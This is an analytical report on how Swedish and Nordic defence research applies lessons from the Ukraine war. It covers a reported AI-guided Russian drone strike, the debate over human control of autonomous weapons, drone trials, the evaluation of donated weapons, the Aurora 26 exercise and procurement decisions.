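On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August, The New York Times was the first to report how that drone worked. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

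In their account, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. It stayed on course by comparing the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise. The drone then crashed into a wall and exploded.

The investigators had several reasons to think that nobody was steering the drones. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are made by the American company Nvidia and cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal strike wasn't encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could therefore see the terrain images and the code, which showed what kinds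 of targets the drone had been trained to attack.

There is strong evidence that no one piloted the drone remotely. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, and it could use terrain images only to navigate. The finding that software chose the final target therefore rests mainly on the code. Ukrainian officials, who have a stake in the matter, have described that code to reporters.

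Some of the physical evidence has outside support. Times reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the newspaper that the computer was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The evidence makes the Ukrainian finding likely, and an independent examination of the code could settle most of the remaining doubt.

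As in the Swedish test, people chose the place and software chose the object. The main difference is that the Russian drone had no link and no pilot on standby, so nobody could have stopped it. People were still responsible for the decision to attack a petrol station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A drone programmed to hit the station's coordinates would have endangered the same civilians.

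Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that the country's forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

An earlier Ukrainian test may have killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed a one-off mission near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. If the account is accurate, human operators were already not controlling every strike before FOI made its forecast. However, the manufacturer has a commercial interest in the claim, and in August Small Wars Journal (2026) treated a report of such a test as unsettled, given "Ukraine's position". Semafor's *Fully autonomous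 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the Zaporizhzhia deaths as the first "Russian-inflicted" ones without a human in the loop, which does not rule out the Bakhmut case.

### Human control

Human rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons that act without human involvement. They argue that such weapons leave machines to interpret international law when deciding what is a legitimate target. Some experts instead think future weapons should be required to have AI, because an unguided bomb or artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit.

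Both arguments depend on what the AI replaces. Software that sometimes recognises civilians and turns away could be better than a shell but worse than an attentive pilot with a good video link. Jamming complicates the comparison because it cuts that link, so the army must choose between attacking with the software and not attacking.

It is hard to find a published FOI position on how much human control there should be over weapons in Ukraine, or on AI decision support (software that helps commanders decide what to do). The closest known work is FOI's wargames on how autonomous systems affect military command, which Nordic Defence Sector has covered.

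Hagström lists legal and ethical questions as part of autonomy research but doesn't say how much control people should keep. He notes the practical difficulty that countries interpret international law differently and the safety standards that turn regulations into technical detail have developed differently across industries. A rule that "a human must decide" would need similar detail before engineers could test a drone against it, such as whether drawing an area on a map counts as deciding.

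## Lessons for Swedish and Nordic defence planning

A lesson from Ukraine holds for Sweden only if it doesn't depend on Ukraine's terrain, climate or air situation. The opponent would probably be the same, since Sweden plans its defence against Russia. Much of the front in Ukraine crosses open farmland, while most of Sweden is forest. In the far north, drones may have to fly in deep cold and weeks of near-darkness. Neither side controls the air over the front in Ukraine, whereas Sweden would fight alongside NATO's air forces.

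### How Norway tests its lessons

In a report for FFI, Norway's counterpart to FOI, Diesen, Karlsen and colleagues (2024) rate each lesson from the war for significance, meaning how solid the evidence is, and for transferability to Norwegian conditions. The report, *Erfaringer fra krigen i Ukraina* ("Experiences from the war in Ukraine"), warns that people in the defence debate tend to apply the war's lessons elsewhere on weak grounds.

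The FFI researchers have to establish what caused an event before they can rate the lesson drawn from it. If a drone attack destroys many Russian armoured vehicles, for example, drones may have gained a lasting advantage over armour, or the unit may have had a bad commander who neglected simple precautions. One attack isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the researchers look for the same pattern in many cases.

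Several lessons rate high on both counts:

| Lesson | Why it applies to Norway | What FFI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones work well | Their advantages come from the technology itself | Combine them with mortars and anti-tank weapons |
| Ground-based air defence can hold off a stronger air force | Norway's fighter bases need protection when a war starts | Mobile systems with mixed ranges and much larger missile stocks |
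| Russia's air force struggles with complex operations | The causes are institutional | Use this in planning scenarios |
| Russia relies on long-range missiles and drones | Its ground forces proved weaker than expected | Protect a few sites, fighter bases first |
| Glide bombs are cheap and hard to stop | Russia would probably use them on a large scale | Air defence that can reach aircraft over Russia |

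The ratings are judgements, and the researchers usually justify them in a sentence or two. Their reasoning about FPV drones is sound but incomplete. A drone can in principle wait above a target or strike from behind a hill in any country, but cold drains batteries and ice forms on propellers, so these tactics may be unavailable on many winter days.

Russian aircraft could hit anything in Norway east of Tana, in the far north-east, with glide bombs without leaving Russian airspace. Norwegian troops there would need long-range air defence and permission to fire into Russia. Diesen and colleagues recommend a separate study of that question, which is as much political as technical.

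Lessons from the stalemate on the ground are harder to apply to a Nordic war. The FFI researchers argue that neither side can force a decision on the ground when neither controls the air, especially when attacking. They aren't sure why Russia failed to win control of the air. Its pilots may have been too poorly trained for large operations, or technology may have shifted the balance towards air defence. If poor training was the cause, NATO's air forces could do much better than Russia's and a Nordic war might move faster. If technology was the cause, NATO's air forces could face the same problem.

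In a follow-up, *Is a Re-Conceptualization of Land/Air Operations Required in View of Lessons Learned*, Diesen (2025) argues that technology now favours defence over attack. Scattered guns and missile launchers can aim at one spot within moments, while tanks have to drive there, and the enemy can see and destroy them on the way. He therefore wants to build ground forces around long-range fire support. Small units would stay dispersed, gather briefly to attack an enemy that artillery had already worn down, and then disperse again. Helicopters and other air transport might become more important than armoured vehicles.

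This argument depends on the enemy being able to see anything that moves. That is a reasonable starting assumption for open country in clear weather, but forest, snowfall and icing could all make it less accurate.

Nordic governments are still buying armoured vehicles. On 27 November 2026, Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, and representatives of Norway, Finland, Lithuania and the Netherlands attended a signing ceremony for a joint purchase of the CV90, a Swedish infantry fighting vehicle, according to the Swedish Government's *Gemensam anskaffning av Stridsfordon 90 med flera allierade* (2026). The purchase may be consistent with the view of FFI researchers, who thought in 2024 that large, expensive platforms were unlikely to disappear but would need better protection or different tactics.

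The joint purchase also fits FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* (2025), which advises Norway's military leadership to prepare for high-intensity combat in the north together with Sweden and Finland.

### Drones for Nordic conditions

In October 2025, FOI's Lars Forssell presented *Drone research for the SwAF* (the Swedish Armed Forces), which lists the technical demands he expected: cold-weather operation, lower signatures, more automation, better manoeuvrability, shorter development cycles and lower cost. A signature is anything that gives a drone away, such as its heat, noise or radar reflection.

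FOI is working on some of these demands, with projects on detecting and removing ice on small drones, calculating and measuring signatures, and improving flight control for quadcopters. The Ukrainian front shows only part of the need for de-icing, since a Swedish drone may have to fly in worse conditions for longer.

Forssell wants lower costs but expects drones to become "more capable, robust and expensive". De-icing equipment adds weight, uses power and costs money, so it makes little sense on an FPV drone that flies once and more sense on a reconnaissance drone that the crew wants back. The FFI researchers recommend a similar compromise, a mix of cheap and expensive systems.

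### Training, wargames and trials

FOI's most direct contribution to training was its summer course for more than 100 Interflex instructors. Topics included systems for reconnaissance and command support. According to Nordic Defence Sector, one participant told FOI that the course gave "a mental image" of having drones in the air around you.

The course was meant to help Ukraine, but the instructors also bring knowledge home. In a video from NATO (2025), a Swedish drone pilot at Interflex says the Swedes learned a lot from the Ukrainians' experience and about how to use it at home. The number of courses doesn't show whether the Swedish forces have since changed how their own units train.

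FOI uses wargames to study how directing machines as well as soldiers affects commanders. *Consequences for Command and Control of Semi-Autonomous Systems for Mechanized Warfare*, by Oskarsson, Svenmarck and colleagues, describes four workshops in which three to seven officers from the Swedish Land Warfare Centre played a board game with FOI researchers. Each workshop had two games, with planning before them and a review after each. According to *UNI-KASS*, FOI's description of the game, the researchers can change the terrain, scenario and pieces to suit the question they are studying.

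In one workshop, the officers first commanded machines that could move to a position, search an area and fire on command, and then more autonomous machines that could, for example, move along a route undetected. The researchers found only small differences between the two. In another workshop, the officers used heavy unmanned combat vehicles, which could do most of an infantry fighting vehicle's jobs and take larger risks but were worse at detecting the enemy.

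The machines gave the commander a heavy workload, whether they belonged to a platoon, a company or a battalion. Oskarsson and colleagues conclude that the machines need some autonomy to be used efficiently. They also list unanswered questions, including which decisions the machines should be allowed to make.

These games avoid part of the transfer problem because Swedish officers played them with Swedish tactics in mind. But some of the machines existed only as concepts. A board game with a few officers can also reveal a workload problem but can't measure how severe it would be in combat.

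Demo Ucav is a demonstration project that FOI runs with FMV and the Armed Forces, using real equipment outdoors. It began in 2023 and has grown to involve hundreds of employees from the three agencies. It aims to build knowledge that will save time when Sweden buys drones later, rather than to develop a finished weapon. In UAS Vision's *Project Demo UCAV Boosts Sweden’s Unmanned Systems Development*, the project manager, FMV's Johan Pakarinen, says that developments in Ukraine have "a major impact on our work" and that the team is in continuous contact with Ukrainian partners. The agencies demonstrated parts of the project in Älvdalen in March 2025, during the exercise Arctic Strike, where drone operators travelled by snowmobile.

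FMV runs the test site at Karlsborg in cooperation with FOI. The Mace and Stork drones there stand in for Russian ones, and Ukrainian soldiers who use such systems daily taught the Swedish staff to fly them. Chomsky reports in *Sweden establishes drone testing hub in Karlsborg* that FMV is also investing in a tracking radar and three mobile optical systems to measure drones' behaviour and signatures. Swedish engineers can use the stand-in drones to test whether a sensor detects a Russian-type drone against a Swedish background.

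FOI also has a growing role in supporting Ukraine. In March 2026, the government instructed FOI, FMV and the Armed Forces to help manage and develop the electronic warfare coalition within the Ukraine Defense Contact Group, a forum of almost 60 countries and organisations that coordinates military aid. According to the Swedish Ministry of Defence, the coalition aims to strengthen Ukraine's electronic warfare and protect its civilians. The work should also teach Swedish specialists about current Russian jamming, although that isn't a stated aim.

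### What happened to the donated weapons

On 30 November 2026 FOI published the evaluation of Swedish arms donations that the government had ordered in January. It covers major systems from support packages 1–17. By the 17th package, Sweden's military support totalled about 48.4 billion kronor, according to the Swedish Government's *Military support to Ukraine*.

FOI examined Swedish systems donated to Ukraine and found that Ukraine had used all of them in combat. Soldiers used portable anti-tank weapons mainly to slow the Russian advance in 2022. The CV90, the Archer artillery system and the Stridsvagn 122 tank supported offensives in 2023–2025 and also helped in defence. Combat Boat 90s helped protect shipping in the Black Sea. FOI credits Swedish maintenance arrangements with keeping many of the systems in service for a long time, as reported in Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI report finds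 that all evaluated Swedish donations to Ukraine have seen combat* (2026).

Research leader Jan Frelin said that because Ukraine had used the systems in combat, they had contributed to its defence, but combat use alone doesn't quite establish that. It shows that the equipment arrived, that Ukrainians could operate and supply it, and that commanders thought it was worth using, but not how much damage it did, what would have happened without it, or whether Sweden could have achieved more by spending the money on something else. To measure that, FOI would need records of losses and results, and preferably a comparison with similar units that had other equipment.

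The term "used in combat" can be broad enough to include the ASC 890 surveillance aircraft. It became operational only in spring 2026, and the Swedish Armed Forces describe it as having the "potential" to contribute to Ukraine's picture of its airspace. The Stridsvagn 122 tank clearly did fight, but FOI isn't certain that any are still in use.

FOI's finding that the RBS 70 resists jamming is useful for Swedish planning because the missile's laser guidance would work the same way in Sweden. However, the operator has to see the target, so fog or heavy snow would limit the missile more than jamming does.

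According to FOI, the donations made Ukraine see Sweden as a reliable partner, and this political effect was more important than the direct military effect. But Frelin says the stronger relationship can't be attributed to these particular weapons. Sweden also gave money, training and other equipment, and the effects are hard to separate.

Sweden donated equipment from existing stocks, which limited what its own forces could do. Shortages of spare parts led to long repair times in Ukraine. Sweden could face the same problem in a long war, because its own units would need the same parts. Training also didn't always reach Ukrainian soldiers who took over the equipment later.

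FOI concludes that new production is the right approach in a war of attrition, which supports a policy the government had already begun to follow. Sweden began to shift from donating stocks to ordering new equipment with the 17th package in September 2024, two years before the evaluation. The Swedish Government's *Faktablad om Sveriges militära stöd till Ukraina* (2026), a fact sheet from May, lists new CV90s co-financed with Denmark and investment in Ukraine's own arms industry.

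### Aurora 26

In April and May 2026, Swedish troops faced Ukrainian drone crews in Aurora 26, a national defence exercise. More than 18,000 soldiers from 13 countries took part (NATO, 2026). Sweden also organised a seminar on drone warfare for the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a group of ten northern European countries. The Ukrainians joined Aurora under the JEF's partnership with Ukraine (JEF, *Drone warfare seminar to focus on Ukrainian frontline experience*, 2026).

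The Ukrainians played the attackers in an exercise on the island of Gotland. Their crews came from the Burevii and Liubart brigades of the National Guard's Azov corps and flew their own reconnaissance and FPV drones, according to ArmyInform's *They stopped the exercise three times* (2026). A pilot with the call sign Tarik said that the Ukrainians repeatedly eliminated Swedish units, Kyiv Post's *‘In Real Life They Would Have Been Dead’* reports. The drills stopped three times, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Operators ‘Defeat’ Swedish Forces During Training* (2026), which cites the Associated Press.

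The Swedes didn't dispute the result. Andreas Gustafsson, who commanded the brigade defending Gotland, called the Ukrainians "miles ahead of us when it comes to drone warfare" in Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Drone Teams ‘Demolish’ NATO Troops in Swedish Exercise*. Jonson told Swedish television, "We know we are inferior to them". Two Ukrainians who had played Russian special forces were milder, telling the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet that Swedish troops "perform well, but still have a long way to go". Polskie Radio's *Sweden admits soldiers lost drone battle to Ukrainians in military exercise* (2026) reports both Jonson's remark and theirs.

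The Aurora exercise is strong evidence that the Swedish units had trouble with experienced drone crews on Swedish ground. On part of the question of whether lessons from Ukraine apply in Sweden, it is therefore better evidence than a report from the Donbas could be. But the exercise took place in spring, on an island with milder weather than northern Sweden, and the crews were among the best in the world. Russian crews might do less well, though it would be unwise to count on that. Exercises are also meant to expose weaknesses, so the Swedes may have learned more from losing than they would have from winning.

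### What Sweden has decided

In January 2026 the government announced 4 billion kronor for unmanned systems and nearly four times as much, about 15 billion kronor (€1.4 billion), for new air defence units. *Swedish military to pump forces, money into mobile drone-defense units* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes mobile companies with short-range weapons that would protect cities, bridges, rail hubs and power plants from drones and cruise missiles. Jonson wanted the units to be simple to produce and maintain, and planned to retrain soldiers from other systems.

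FFI's advice suggests a difficulty with that list, because air defence in a large, thinly populated country can cover only a few places. FFI would start with fighter bases. Sweden will also have to choose, since a company guarding a bridge cannot also protect an air base or a brigade. An inquiry into drones in civil defence followed in June 2026, extending the subject beyond the armed forces.

There is little public evidence that FOI caused these decisions. Gosselin-Malo reports that the air defence plan followed a series of drone intrusions in Europe, including suspicious activity near Gothenburg's airport and the naval base at Karlskrona. The government also has other sources of advice. *Autonoma örlogsfartyg* ("Autonomous warships"), a Swedish article on naval automation, mentions that for 2025 the government ordered the Armed Forces to report their own lessons from Ukraine about AI and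 unmanned systems. FOI is most clearly linked to a much smaller purchase, the FPV drones for Interflex, on which it planned to give advice.

### Is Sweden adapting too slowly?

The critics have evidence from both military exercises and procurement. Kozache, a Ukrainian who took part in the Aurora exercise, said that ordinary NATO soldiers were trying to learn but couldn't change the system themselves. In the Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game*, he calls for action "on the highest level" to remove bureaucratic obstacles.

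On the day FOI published its evaluation, the Swedish Agency for Defence Analysis (MTFA) released an interim report that found similar concerns. It found that people often see defence acquisition as too slow for today's needs, and MTFA analyst Jens Lusua said they regard the routines as partly outdated. Lusua also warned that haste can create quality problems later. The findings are preliminary and based on interviews, and a case study of drone systems is still under way, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish analysis agency finds defence acquisition too slow for current needs* (2026).

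The main argument against Sweden copying everything Ukraine does is that some of it is a response to shortages. Diesen and colleagues point out that Ukrainians have replaced missing military equipment with adapted civilian products, some of them paid for through public collections. They also argue that FPV drones can't replace artillery, which delivers far more fire over an area in a short time. A country that can afford enough shells and missiles may need fewer drones than Ukraine does. Drone designs also change within weeks, so a large stock bought in 2026 could be obsolete before a war began.

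This is a good argument against buying huge stocks of today's drones, but a weaker one for waiting. Sweden could keep its stocks modest and still arrange for factories to increase production quickly, with contracts that allow frequent design changes. The Norwegian Government's military drone strategy, *Dronestrategi for forsvarssektoren*, similarly calls for flexible concepts and rapid innovation.

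Some of Kozache's complaints about Gotland concerned habits that shortages don't explain, such as NATO crews paying too little attention to their pilots' safety. Soldiers need good habits however many drones their army has, and they can practise them before the next procurement contract is ready. After Aurora, the Armed Forces' chief of staff, Carl-Johan Edström, promised more intensive training, new drone systems and continued instruction from Ukrainians.
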